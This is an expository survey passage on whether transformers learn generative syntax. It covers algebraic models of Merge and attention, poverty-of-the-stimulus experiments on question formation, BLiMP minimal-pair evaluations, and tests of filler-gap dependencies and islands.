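| Tree | Value of the tree | Value of its two-word phrase | After the threshold | Value of the remainder | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {{the, cat}, sleeps} | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
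| {{cat, sleeps}, the} | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| {{the, sleeps}, cat} | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 |

The value φ(T) is the same for all three trees because it depends only on the head and on which words the tree contains, so it can't distinguish the correct grouping from the others. The factorisation can, because it selects a phrase only in the correct tree. But the weights in the example were chosen for convenience, and experiments would be needed to show whether a real network's weights would favour correct trees in this way.

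### Random weights fit too

The fact that attention gives a character shows little about attention, because any assignment of numbers to trees also gives one. As Marcolli and Skigin note, workspaces form what mathematicians call the free commutative algebra on trees. "Free" means that the trees satisfy no equations beyond those that hold for any multiplication in which order and grouping don't matter, so every workspace is a product of trees in exactly one way. One can therefore give each tree any number and define the value of a workspace as the product of the values of its trees, and the condition on products holds automatically. For sums of workspaces, Marcolli and colleagues multiply each workspace's value by its coefficient and take the largest result, whatever the numbers are.

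Random attention weights therefore also define a character, as does a rule that gives each tree the value 1 divided by its number of words, or one that rolls a die for each tree. The definition of φ uses only the fact that the weights lie between 0 and 1, not how the queries and keys produced them. The choice of head function does not matter either, as Marcolli and colleagues acknowledge. If "cat" were the head of the sentence, the tree would have the value 0.6 instead of 0.7, and φ would still be a character. The factorisation does not exclude any of these cases, since it can be applied to any character.

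Marcolli and colleagues are still right that attention is compatible with the algebra of Merge. But almost any system that produces numbers is compatible with it in the same sense, so we learn nothing about transformers in particular from this result. They also say that, given their model, one should expect to detect syntactic relations in attention. That doesn't follow, because random weights satisfy the same algebra and would pick out subjects only by chance. If trained networks do better, the explanation must lie in their training and design.

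Marcolli and colleagues stress that a character also doesn't have to preserve the coproduct, which Merge needs to take trees apart. In their theory, only syntax has an operation that builds structure. Meaning has just a notion of nearness, so the map from trees to meanings has no operation to match with Merge. If attention belongs on the meaning side, as they propose, the question of whether attention carries out Merge doesn't arise in their formalism.

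### One attention head, one layer, no word order

In the calculation for "the cat sleeps", a linguist supplied the tree and the choice of syntactic heads. The network supplied only two rows of weights, from a single attention head in a single layer.

This simplified network is too weak to detect some of the relations it is supposed to detect. "Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contain the same three words. If a word's vector depends only on the word, and order plays no part, "chase" distributes its attention the same way in both sentences. The noun that gets more attention is the subject in one sentence and the object in the other, so no query and key matrices can make "is the subject of" detectable in both. A real transformer doesn't have this problem, because position vectors and lower layers make the vector for "dogs" depend on where the word stands and what surrounds it. Unlike the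 simplified network, most current language models also mask later words, so "chase" could not attend to its object at all.

In *Generative Linguistics versus Generative AI*, a Caltech lecture that repeats the argument, Marcolli (2024) reviews a 2021 analysis of very small transformers by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. In one-layer models, most attention heads attended to the previous token and practically none attended two or more tokens back. Marcolli says this pattern "would totally miss syntactic structures", apart from those that happen to line up with neighbouring words. With two layers, one attention head can work on the output of another, and together they can reach more distant positions, such as the subject. Marcolli sees the first signs of syntactic rules there. She leaves open whether the depth of a tree is related to the number of layers, and whether anyone can find a circuit in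 a trained model that performs Merge.

The algebraic result does not show that transformers represent a grammar in any of the five senses. It does not determine which strings a network accepts (a). Both the structures (b) and the operation that builds them (c) come from outside the network. The result does not involve training (d), and Marcolli and colleagues are certain that transformers in anything like their present form don't connect syntax and meaning as human brains do (e). Attention-detectability could provide evidence about the structures (b), but only through measurements on trained networks.

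### Syntax as an inverse problem

Marcolli and colleagues have a positive proposal about what transformers do, which doesn't depend on the character condition. They picture meanings as points in a space where distance measures similarity. A phrase gets a point on the line between the points for its two parts, and its position on that line depends on how strongly the parts are associated and which of them is the head. "Bites man" lies between "bites" and "man", and "dog bites man" lies between "dog" and "bites man". "Man bites dog" ends up somewhere else. Joining the points by lines draws a copy of the syntactic tree in the space of meanings. (Unlike tensor products, the construction doesn't need a left and a right branch.)

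They compare this copy to a photograph, since it records the trees but not the process that built them. On their account, a language model learns from text already shaped by syntax and ends up with an imperfect image of the trees in its queries, keys and attention weights. Recovering the trees and the operation that built them from this image is an inverse problem, in which one works back from effects to causes. They suspect that the problem is computationally hard, requiring computation that grows rapidly with the depth of the trees, and suggest that this may be why language models did badly on some tests of syntax. They don't prove that it is hard, and a model can also fail such tests for simpler reasons, such as too little training.

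Marcolli and colleagues compare language models to particle detectors. Quantum field theory describes particle interactions with diagrams, but a detector records only the particles that come out at the end, and physicists have to infer the interaction from those. For example, they infer from pairs of photons that a Higgs boson was produced and decayed, although many other processes also produce photon pairs. Marcolli and colleagues argue that a model's weights similarly contain traces of syntax amid statistical noise, so language models no more refute generative syntax than detectors refute quantum field theory.

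The comparison is fair in that a device can work well without refuting a theory of what it measures. But the theory of the Higgs boson predicted how often the boson should appear and what it should decay into, and if physicists had found nothing, that would have counted against the theory. Generative linguists would need a similar prediction about language models, some pattern in the weights that should be present if Merge is right and absent if it is wrong. The character condition can't provide one, because all weights satisfy it. Attention-detectability comes closer, since a network can fail the test. But other theories of grammar would also lead one to expect that verbs attend to their subjects. Dependency grammar, for example, links words directly and has no Merge, so a positive result would not favour Merge over it.

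### Encoding Merge in waves

To represent Merge itself, a system must meet stricter conditions than those that define a character. Marcolli and Berwick (2026) set out two of them in *Encoding syntactic objects and Merge operations in function spaces*, a paper about brain waves. First, the system must have an operation with the same algebraic properties as Merge, which is commutative (order doesn't matter) but not associative (grouping does), so {{the, tall}, child} differs from {the, {tall, child}}. Second, the encoding must be faithful, so that different trees never get the same code. A map that gives every tree the value 0.7 is a valid character, but it fails the second condition.

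Vector addition cannot represent Merge because it is associative. The sum of the vectors for "the", "tall" and "child" is the same however they are grouped, so it does not preserve the tree. A weighted average that always gives the first vector a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3 does depend on the grouping, but it also depends on the order of the vectors. An average with equal weights depends on the grouping and not the order, so it meets the first condition. It fails the second because different trees can get the same vector. With four words, for example, {{a, b}, {c, d}} and {{a, c}, {b, d}} both become the sum of a quarter of each word's vector.

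Marcolli and Berwick solve the problem by letting the weight depend on the numbers. Their operation combines x and y into

x ⊕ y = the smallest value of λx + (1 − λ)y + ln(λ² + (1 − λ)²)/β, for λ between 0 and 1

The first two terms are a weighted average. The last is the negative of the second Rényi entropy, divided by β. This term is lowest when the weights are equal and zero when one of them is 1. The formula therefore favors both a low average and even weights, and β sets the balance between them. The choice of entropy matters because the more familiar Shannon entropy would make the operation associative again.

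The numbers 0, 1 and 2, with β = 1, show that the grouping matters:

- Grouping 0 and 1 first: 0 ⊕ 1 ≈ −0.26 (with λ ≈ 0.63), and −0.26 ⊕ 2 ≈ −0.26.
- Grouping 1 and 2 first: 1 ⊕ 2 ≈ 0.74, and 0 ⊕ 0.74 ≈ −0.36.

Ordinary addition would give 3 both times. In the first calculation the 2 has no effect on the result, because when two numbers differ by 2/β or more, the best choice is to put all the weight on the smaller one.

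In the paper, each word corresponds to a wave, a function of time and of location in the brain, and ⊕ combines two waves point by point. Marcolli and Berwick prove that this turns every syntactic tree into a function in the same space as the words' waves, and that merging two trees corresponds to applying ⊕ to their functions. They also prove that different trees get different functions, as long as the words' waves have no special relations to one another. They describe Internal Merge this way too.

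A simpler version uses plain sine waves, and merging two words brings their waves into step by combining their phases with ⊕. For Internal Merge, the brain would have to recover the parts of a phrase from the combined phase. This is possible for almost any choice of phases with up to eight words, but not always with nine, because a word can drop out, as seen above. Suppose that β = 1 and that all the words start with the same phase. Each round of merging lowers the phase by ln 2, or about 0.69, so a balanced tree of eight words, which takes three rounds, ends up about 2.08 lower. A ninth word with the original phase is then more than 2 away, so it does not affect the result. Marcolli and Berwick consider eight words enough for a wide range of syntactic phenomena, but they concede that sine waves do not capture everything in the general model.

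The theorem doesn't carry over to transformers. Its proof assumes that the functions for the words are linearly independent, which is possible in an infinite-dimensional space of functions. A transformer's vocabulary has far more tokens than its vectors have dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be linearly independent. The operation ⊕ also differs from attention. It uses a separate weight at every point of the wave, based on the two values there, whereas an attention head computes one weight from a query and a key and applies it to the whole value vector. A feedforward network could approximate ⊕, since it is a continuous function of two numbers, but this doesn't show that training would ever lead a transformer to something like it. Marcolli and Berwick don't make the corresponding claim for the brain either. They present their construction as a proof that such an encoding is possible.

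## Do transformers learn hierarchical rules from plain text?

Small transformers trained on artificial English often learn the structural rule for questions, even when the training examples fit a word-order rule equally well. Transformers trained on about as much real English as a child hears have not learned it, although models trained on billions of words handle the same questions well. Linguists care about this gap because one of their main arguments for an innate grammar is that children get so little evidence.

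### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

Examples never determine a rule by themselves. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) illustrates this with a learner who hears a blue triangle called a "blick". The word could mean "triangle" or "blue object", and whatever leads the learner to choose one meaning over the other is called an inductive bias.

Chomsky argued that children are in this position with questions. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set the argument out in steps. Applied to questions, they are:

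1. A child has to find the right rule among many candidates, such as moving the first auxiliary (a verb like "is", "can" or "does") and moving the main clause's auxiliary.
2. The sentences children hear are too few and too ambiguous to eliminate the wrong candidates.
3. Children nevertheless arrive at the right rule.
4. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learning procedure could do this.
5. So children must have biases specific to language that guide them to the right rule.

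The first three steps show that children have some bias, but not that it is specific to language. A general preference for simple explanations, for example, might also favour the structural rule. Futrell and Mahowald add that the bias could be a soft preference that enough data would override. Step 4 is based only on what researchers can currently explain, so a general-purpose network that learned the structural rule from a child's input would undermine it.

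The evidence for step 2 comes from counts of questions like "Is the man who is tall happy?" These make up less than 0.1 percent of the sentences spoken to children, according to a 2002 estimate by Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues found 0.22 percent in their own mixture of speech and simple written texts. At that rate, if sentences average five to ten words, ten million words would contain roughly 2,000 to 4,500 such questions. Children also get indirect evidence from other constructions, such as verbs that agree with a distant subject.

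Step 3 holds only from a certain age. In Crain and Nakayama's experiment, children up to four years and seven months old formed 38 percent of the questions correctly, and older children formed 80 percent correctly. The children's typical mistakes were like "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?", which repeats an auxiliary but moves the right one to the front. Children rarely make mistakes that follow the word-order rule.

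### Networks trained on ambiguous examples

McCoy, Frank and Linzen put networks in the child's position by training them to turn statements with a 75-word vocabulary into questions, using only examples that fit both rules. In "the newts do see my yak who does fly", for example, the first auxiliary is also the main one, so both rules put "do" at the front. They then tested the networks on statements like "the newts who don't fly do see my yak", where the structural rule puts "do" at the front and the word-order rule puts "don't" there. Training also included statements of this type, but the networks only had to copy them.

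One study tested recurrent networks, not transformers, and trained each design 100 times. To form questions, most designs moved the first auxiliary. A few usually moved the main one, but even these failed a second task, which was to put sentences like "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The networks made the verb agree with the nearest noun ("swim") almost every time.

Only a network that built its vectors along the correct syntactic tree of each sentence passed both tests, with median scores of 99 and 94 percent. It scored 5 and 7 percent with trees that always branched to the right. An ordinary network whose input contained brackets marking the correct phrases scored 35 and 0 percent. McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation may require syntactic structure in the architecture. Two other teams reported in 2021 and 2022 that transformers also followed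 word order in such tasks.

For transformers, that conclusion is now out of date. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that the earlier teams had stopped training too soon. Training usually stops when accuracy on new examples of the familiar kind no longer improves, and at that point the transformers scored below 40 percent on the unfamiliar questions and below 50 percent on tense. After 300,000 steps, the averages over ten runs had risen to almost 90 percent on questions and almost 80 percent on tense. Researchers call such late generalisation grokking. Networks with an intermediate number of layers usually succeeded, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely did.

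A second difference lay in what the networks had to predict. The earlier teams trained their transformers to produce the question when given the statement. A language model instead learns to predict the whole sequence, including the statement, an instruction to form a question, and the question itself. For "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", the earlier training scored only the ten symbols of the question, whereas language modelling scores all 21 symbols in the sequence, counting the instruction and punctuation marks. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives on five tasks, including German questions and English passives. Only language modelling produced good generalisation on all five. On English questions it averaged 76 percent, and the best result for any other objective, after a search over network sizes,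 was 60 percent. A recurrent network also learned the structural rule when trained as a language model.

The 76 percent average includes runs with very different scores, some as high as 100 percent. It does not mean that the networks had discarded the word-order rule. Ahuja and colleagues switched off selected attention heads in a network that was still scoring only 30 percent on the test questions. One of the resulting subnetworks scored 100 percent on them. Another scored 0 percent but still answered all the familiar questions correctly, as a network following the word-order rule would. Both subnetworks remained detectable through most of training. The researchers had used test examples to choose the heads, but the same procedure found no such subnetworks in untrained networks. After they added to the training data 10,000 examples that fitted only the structural rule, they could no longer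 find a word-order subnetwork.

### Why the structural rule can be the simpler one

Moving the first auxiliary sounds simpler than moving the main one. Ahuja and colleagues argue that for a language model the comparison is different, because the model has to account for whole sentences and not just for one movement. They adopted a method that Amy Perfors and colleagues had used in 2011 and compared complete grammars by Bayes' rule:

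p(grammar | data) ∝ p(data | grammar) × p(grammar)

The first factor on the right measures how well the grammar fits the data. The second, the prior, is smaller for grammars with more categories and rules. Their example was subject-verb agreement. A context-free grammar made each verb agree with its subject, and a regular grammar made it agree with the nearest noun. The training data were the 120 sentence types that both grammars generate, where a type is a sequence such as "determiner, singular noun, verb".

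The context-free grammar needed 25 categories and 38 rules, while the regular one needed 41 categories and 63 rules. A context-free grammar can use the same noun phrase rules for subjects and objects, but a regular grammar has to repeat them. Each extra category halves the prior, so the regular grammar's 16 extra categories alone reduce its prior by a factor of about 65,000. The table gives logarithms, so numbers closer to zero are better.

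| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free, agreement with the subject | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Regular, agreement with the nearest noun | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| A list of the sentence types | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any category may follow any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the context-free grammar has the best total. Transformers trained on sentences of these types made the verb agree with its subject nearly every time on the new types. With only 12 types, the grammar that allows any order has the best total, because there is too little variety to justify a more elaborate one. Transformers trained on those 12 types showed no preference between making the verb agree with its subject and making it agree with the nearest noun.

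The match is suggestive, but it rests on two datasets and a handful of grammars, and it does not show that training a network amounts to weighing grammars by Bayes' rule. If the explanation is right, a general preference for simplicity can fill the role that a language-specific bias has in step 5 of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

The rule a transformer learns also depends heavily on the other sentences in its training data. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept the ambiguous questions and changed only the statements that the transformer had to copy. When no statement had a relative clause in the middle, as "the newts who don't fly do see my yak" does, all 50 training runs failed to learn the structural rule. When every statement had one, most runs learned it. With a mixture, some runs learned the structural rule and others the word-order rule, although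 they differed only in their random starting point.

The statements that made the difference are only indirect evidence about how questions are formed, since copying a statement does not show how to turn it into a question. Transformers evidently have no fixed preference for hierarchical rules, and the rule they learn depends on which one is useful for the rest of the data. We therefore cannot infer what a child's input would teach from an experiment with a few dozen words.

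### Training on as much text as a child hears

Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, trained small transformers and recurrent networks on 8.5 million words from CHILDES, which contains transcribed conversations with children, after removing the children's own speech. American children hear about 10 to 33 million words by the age of three, so the training set was near the low end of a realistic range. Its sentences average five words, compared with 25 on Wikipedia.

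The networks learned the general patterns of this speech well, predicting new text from the collection better than a five-gram model, which looks only at the previous four words. The test of question formation compared the probabilities they gave to six question versions of a sentence such as "the dog who has seen a boy did try". The versions differed in which auxiliary was placed at the front and which, if any, was deleted from its old position. The transformers most often gave the highest probability to "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?" rather than the correct "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" Their preferred version was consistent with a purely structural rule only 27 percent of the time, even counting versions that repeated the main auxiliary, a mistake children make.

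In a second experiment, the networks turned statements into questions after training on 10,870 statement-question pairs taken from the conversations. On ordinary sentences they almost always picked the right first word, but when the two rules gave different answers, they followed word order more often than structure. For some pairs of auxiliaries they followed neither rule and usually put the same word first, wherever it stood in the statement.

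Yedetore and colleagues think their results favour the view that only a learner with a hierarchical bias can learn as children do, since transformers and recurrent networks are the best general-purpose learners of text available. They grant that another general-purpose learner might succeed. The training objective cannot explain the failure, because these networks also learned by predicting the next word. But the artificial experiments show that the same architecture can learn either rule, depending on depth, training time and data, so a failure under one set of conditions is weak evidence about all general-purpose learners.

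Yang and colleagues tried larger amounts of text. They trained transformers like GPT-2 on 10 to 100 million words, mostly speech in the smaller collections, with more stories and simple encyclopedia articles in the largest. The test used minimal pairs, so guessing would score 50 percent. Besides questions, it covered three other rules that linguists cite in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments:

- Reflexives need a nearby antecedent, so "The boy said the girl likes himself" is wrong.
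- Question words cannot link to certain positions, known as islands, so "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is wrong.
- "Want to" sometimes resists contraction, so "Who do you wanna laugh?" is wrong, though "When do you wanna laugh?" is fine.

| Accuracy, percent | 10 million words | 50 million | 100 million | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.0 | 54.1 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
| Reflexives | 53.4 | 62.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
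| Islands | 67.9 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| "Wanna" | 64.9 | 75.2 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

Training on ten times as much text improved every score except the one for questions. Removing all the sentences that bear directly on the four rules made little consistent difference. Yang and colleagues conclude from this that transformers can extract hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone. That conclusion is too strong for questions. After training on 10 million words without the direct evidence, the transformers scored 55.7 percent on questions, while a five-gram model, which cannot represent a relative clause of any length, scored 60.7 percent.

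The original GPT-2, which has the same architecture, was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, or nearly seven billion words at six characters per word including the space. A child hears an estimated 6 to 60 million words by the age of five, so GPT-2 was trained on roughly a hundred to a thousand times as many. Its poor score on "wanna" probably reflects how seldom people write the word. GPT-5.4, a much larger and more recent OpenAI model, scored above 90 percent on every part of the test. Text alone can therefore lead to the right preferences, but nobody has shown that as many words as a child hears would be enough.

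The comparison with children is rough, because children answered by speaking or by acting out sentences with toys. Even so, on reflexives, children scored 57.5 percent at about four and 89.4 percent at about six, while the transformers reached 73 percent after 100 million words. Children also hear intonation and see what people are talking about, and the transcripts include neither.

These scores also may not be a ceiling. Yang and colleagues stopped training when performance on held-out text no longer improved, the practice that had hidden the structural rule in the artificial experiments. Nobody knows whether longer training would help here, and it would mean repeating the same sentences many times, unlike the speech children hear from their parents.

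Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train better models on human-sized amounts of text. It is still unsettled whether models can learn islands from this data. A 2025 study found that models trained on 10 to 100 million words of it failed to learn two kinds of island, on stricter tests than Yang and colleagues used.

### Building structure into the model

If general-purpose networks need too much text, a head start might help. Yang and colleagues tested three kinds on the 10-million-word collection. They trained a transformer on nested brackets before English, pushed its attention to follow the syntactic links a parser had found in the training sentences, or made it focus on recent words at first and gradually relaxed this limit, in imitation of a child's growing memory. The parser's links helped most on broad tests of grammar. On the four rules above, the gains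 were small and uneven. The links helped with questions and reflexives, while brackets combined with the memory limit helped with islands.

*Dependency Transformer Grammars* (Zhao, Lou and Tu, 2024) takes a more thorough approach, in which the model generates the syntactic tree together with the sentence. To produce "the child sleeps", the transformer first writes "the" and "child", then an instruction that makes "the" depend on "child". While processing this instruction, it can attend only to the two words it is joining. The resulting vector replaces both words, and later steps cannot attend to the originals. The model then writes "sleeps" and makes "child" depend on it in the same way. Like External Merge, this operation combines two objects into one, except that one of them always counts as the head.

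The table compares this model with two ordinary transformers. BLiMP is a large collection of English minimal pairs, and the last column gives the score on a separate set of controlled syntax tests.

| Model | BLiMP | Syntax tests |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| Words and tree instructions, ordinary attention | 77.3 | 81.1 |
| Words and tree instructions, restricted attention | 76.1 | 83.9 |

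On the syntax tests, the full model beat the baseline by 7.3 points, and an ordinary transformer trained with tree instructions beat it by 4.5. On BLiMP, the ordinary transformer with instructions did best. So more of the benefit came from seeing trees during training than from the special attention. Those trees came from an existing parser, which no child has, so the experiment shows that structural information helps, but not that a learner could do without it.

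Chesi, who had criticised his fellow minimalists for leaving Merge underspecified, has tried to build something like it into a small recurrent network. *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling* (Chesi, 2025) describes this network, which his team entered in the 2024 BabyLM Challenge. The team compared several formulas for combining two word vectors. The formula that predicted best joined the vectors end to end and compressed the result to the original length. It is sensitive to the order of the words, whereas ignoring order is a defining property of Merge. Adding the vectors or multiplying them entry by entry ignores order, but these formulas predicted less well.

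Although the network barely reached the baseline on BLiMP, Chesi takes its consistency as a sign of coherent linguistic behaviour. Within a given phenomenon, it chose the same type of sentence, whether grammatical or ungrammatical, more than 80 percent of the time. But a network that always chose the sentence with the more common words could be just as consistent while getting the grammar wrong.

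Meta-learning builds in a bias without changing the architecture or supplying syntax trees. Researchers define a family of possible languages based on a linguistic theory, then have a network learn many of them, adjusting its starting weights so that it learns the next one more easily. *Not-So-Strange Love* (McCoy, 2026) reports that a network trained this way on languages defined by a generative theory of syllables learned new syllable patterns from 100 examples, while an ordinary network needed 20,000. The meta-trained network could still learn patterns that the theory rules out, but only with far more data. In 2025, McCoy and Thomas Griffiths extended the method to the kinds of formal patterns that grammars produce.

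The weights of an ordinary network can therefore encode a bias towards certain grammars, and that bias can vary in strength. The method does not explain where such a bias would come from in people, for whom evolution would have had to take the place of the earlier training. McCoy also suggests that existing language models may have acquired structural biases from the computer code in their training data, since code is full of explicit nesting. If they did, their success with questions would not show what models can learn from plain text alone.

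## Do language models' judgments follow the rules of syntax?

Large language models usually give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one that differs from it in one respect. They do worst on rare constructions with displaced phrases. When researchers ask models directly whether a sentence is grammatical, the answers can be much less accurate than the probabilities, and linguists disagree about which better measures what a model has learned.

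### Comparing the probabilities of two sentences

Take the minimal pair "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". With invented numbers, the probabilities of the successive words multiply as follows:

| | With "are" | With "is" |
|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinet" | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| "are" or "is" | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| "on" | 0.20 | 0.15 |
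| "the" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "table" | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Whole sentence | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The grammatical sentence is about three times as probable, so the model passes on this pair. The first five words are the same in both sentences, so they do not affect the comparison. A score of 80 percent on a set of pairs means the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in 80 percent of them, regardless of the margin.

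Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why comparing the probabilities of a correct sentence and a faulty version of it can test a model's grammar. A speaker has a message in mind and usually words it correctly. If people express the message with probability m and make one particular mistake with probability e, the correct sentence has a probability of about m and the faulty one about m × e. Dividing the second probability by the first cancels m and leaves only e, the probability of the mistake.

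Comparing the probabilities of two sentences is not a fair test of a model's grammar when the sentences have different meanings. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", because people write about one moon far more often than about several. The fair comparison is between "The moon emerge" and "The moon emerges", which have the same intended meaning.

Some critics object that people can judge a sentence on its own, so if a model's probabilities reflected grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues looked for such a threshold with GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. Both models got about 80 percent of minimal pairs right. But when the researchers pooled all the sentences and drew one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence at random, the grammatical one scored higher at most 75 percent of the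 time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That maximum includes scores corrected for sentence length, which separated the two groups somewhat better than raw probabilities did.

If a sentence's probability depends partly on how likely its message is, a long grammatical sentence about something unusual can easily be less probable than a short ungrammatical one about something common. The probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences should therefore overlap, and the lack of a threshold between them is no evidence that a model has failed to learn grammar. Success on minimal pairs also does not show that a model distinguishes grammatical sentences from likely ones.

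### From agreement to BLiMP

Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg began this line of research in 2016 with subject-verb agreement. They tested recurrent networks on sentences from Wikipedia. Networks trained to predict whether the verb was singular or plural erred less than 1 percent of the time, but did worse when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. Networks trained only to predict the next word made many more agreement errors.

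A network can sometimes predict the right verb form from the meaning of the words. In 2018, Kristina Gulordava and colleagues removed that clue by replacing the content words with random ones of the same category, which gave sentences like "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously". Recurrent networks trained on text in four languages still predicted long-distance agreement reliably, and in Italian they did almost as well as people.

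Two years later Alex Warstadt and colleagues released BLiMP, which extends the method to most of the topics in an English syntax course. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) describes it as 67 sets of 1,000 pairs in 12 broader categories, which a program generated and English speakers then checked. An individual speaker agreed with the expected answer on about 89 percent of pairs, so a model with that score does about as well as one person. The speakers' combined judgment agreed on about 96 percent.

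The average hides large differences between phenomena. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports scores for five models that the researchers trained themselves. The examples here are simpler than the ones in BLiMP:

| What the pair tests | Example | Accuracy, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | that dog / those dog | 94.1 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | The keys to the cabinet are / is | 90.1 |
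| Agreement across a relative clause | The keys that open the cabinet are / is | 73.6 |
| Reflexive after a relative clause | The girls who met Ann hurt themselves / herself | 59.1 |
| Reflexive at the front | It is herself that Ann admires / that admires Ann | 55.4 |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so the models had learned very little about the last two. Their scores on those two also varied by eight or nine points between models.

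*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review that collected English BLiMP scores from 25 papers, found that scores rise with the size of the model and the amount of training text. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), which tested 77 models on minimal pairs in Quebec French, also found that larger models score higher. The best recent English scores come from *Explain-then-Process* (2025), which asked models for judgments instead of comparing probabilities. GPT-4o reached 95.2 percent and a Claude Sonnet model 92.7 percent, both above the level of an individual speaker. But the models had first received a written explanation of the relevant rule, so the scores also reflect an ability to follow instructions. The explanation raised GPT-4o's score from 73.3 to 98.7 percent on words like "anybody" that need a negative. It helped much less with reflexives and with islands, the positions that question words cannot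 link to.

BLiMP has its own weakness, because the program that generated its sentences did little to ensure that they made sense. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) lists pairs that a model judged wrongly. In one, the correct sentence is "Who would actresses' hiding most guests stun", but the model gave a higher probability to "Who would actresses' hiding stun most guests". Many English speakers would find both sentences hard to understand on first reading.

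### Filler-gap dependencies and islands

A filler-gap dependency is harder to test than agreement, because the filler and the gap each require the other. Researchers therefore use four sentences instead of two:

| | No gap | Gap after "saw" |
|---|---|---|
| "that" | I know that the child saw the dog yesterday | I know that the child saw yesterday (ungrammatical) |
| "what" | I know what the child saw the dog yesterday (ungrammatical) | I know what the child saw yesterday |

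Researchers measure surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, which is high for unexpected words. For example, if "yesterday" has a probability of 1/64 after "I know that the child saw" and 1/8 after "I know what the child saw", its surprisal falls from 6 bits to 3, so "what" makes the gap less surprising. In the sentences without a gap, "what" should make "the dog" more surprising. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) counts an item as passed only if both effects go in the expected direction, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

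Inside an island, both effects should disappear. English speakers reject "I know what the child saw the dog that chased yesterday", in which the gap is inside a relative clause. A model that respects the island should not expect a gap there, even if "what" came earlier. After the island ends, it should expect a gap again if "what" still has no role in the sentence. Ethan Wilcox, Roger Levy and Richard Futrell tested this in *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019). Their recurrent networks often suppressed the expectation inside islands and recovered it afterwards, though not completely.

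In later work that included transformers, Wilcox, Futrell and Levy concluded that language models learn many of the English island constraints. *Looking forward* (2025) points out that the training data presumably contained no violations of these constraints, so the models must have learned them as a by-product of predicting words.

A simpler explanation is that a network loses track of "what" in any complicated sentence, which would look like obeying islands. Norwegian can test this because it allows links into some embedded questions and relative clauses that are islands in English. A network that had lost the filler would fail on the Norwegian sentences that speakers accept. Anastasia Kobzeva and colleagues ran this test in 2023 and extended it to compare Norwegian and English in 2025. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) describes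 the 2023 results as mixed.

Some islands also have exceptions. English speakers reject a question that takes an object out of only one of two joined clauses, such as "Which film did Ann praise and Tom hate the play?" They accept a question with a gap in both clauses, such as "Which film did Ann praise and Tom hate?" Linguists call this across-the-board movement. Another exception is the parasitic gap, which is possible only because the sentence contains another gap. In "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", the gap after "to" is inside a subject, which is an island, and the gap after "annoy" makes it acceptable. A model that has learned only to avoid gaps in islands will get these exceptions wrong.

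Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir reported in 2024 that networks trained on roughly as many words as a child hears failed on both constructions. One network improved considerably when they added examples of the constructions to its training text, which they took as support for the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, repeated the test with eight models and added a third rule, which allows "Who did you say loves Sue?" but not "Who did you say that loves Sue?" All the models except Llama-3.2-3b preferred the ungrammatical sentence in most pairs, for all three phenomena. GPT-2, which failed, had been trained on far more text than any child hears, and the Llama model on about a thousand times as much as GPT-2.

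Ziv and colleagues call their criterion "extremely lenient" because any preference for the grammatical sentence counts, however small. But the test compares single words that differ in more than grammar. After "Who did you say that", it requires "Sue" to be more probable than "loves". A model could correctly give a total probability of 0.95 to words that begin a subject and only 0.02 to verbs, and still fail, because "Sue" is one of thousands of possible subjects and might get 0.0001 while "loves" gets 0.0002. In the parasitic-gap pairs, "soon" is compared with "you", which is very common after "annoy". The four-sentence design controls for such differences by measuring the same word with and without the filler. So the failures are weaker evidence than they appear, although they are consistent with those of 2024. Ziv and colleagues also acknowledge that recent versions of ChatGPT seem to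 handle the rule about "that".

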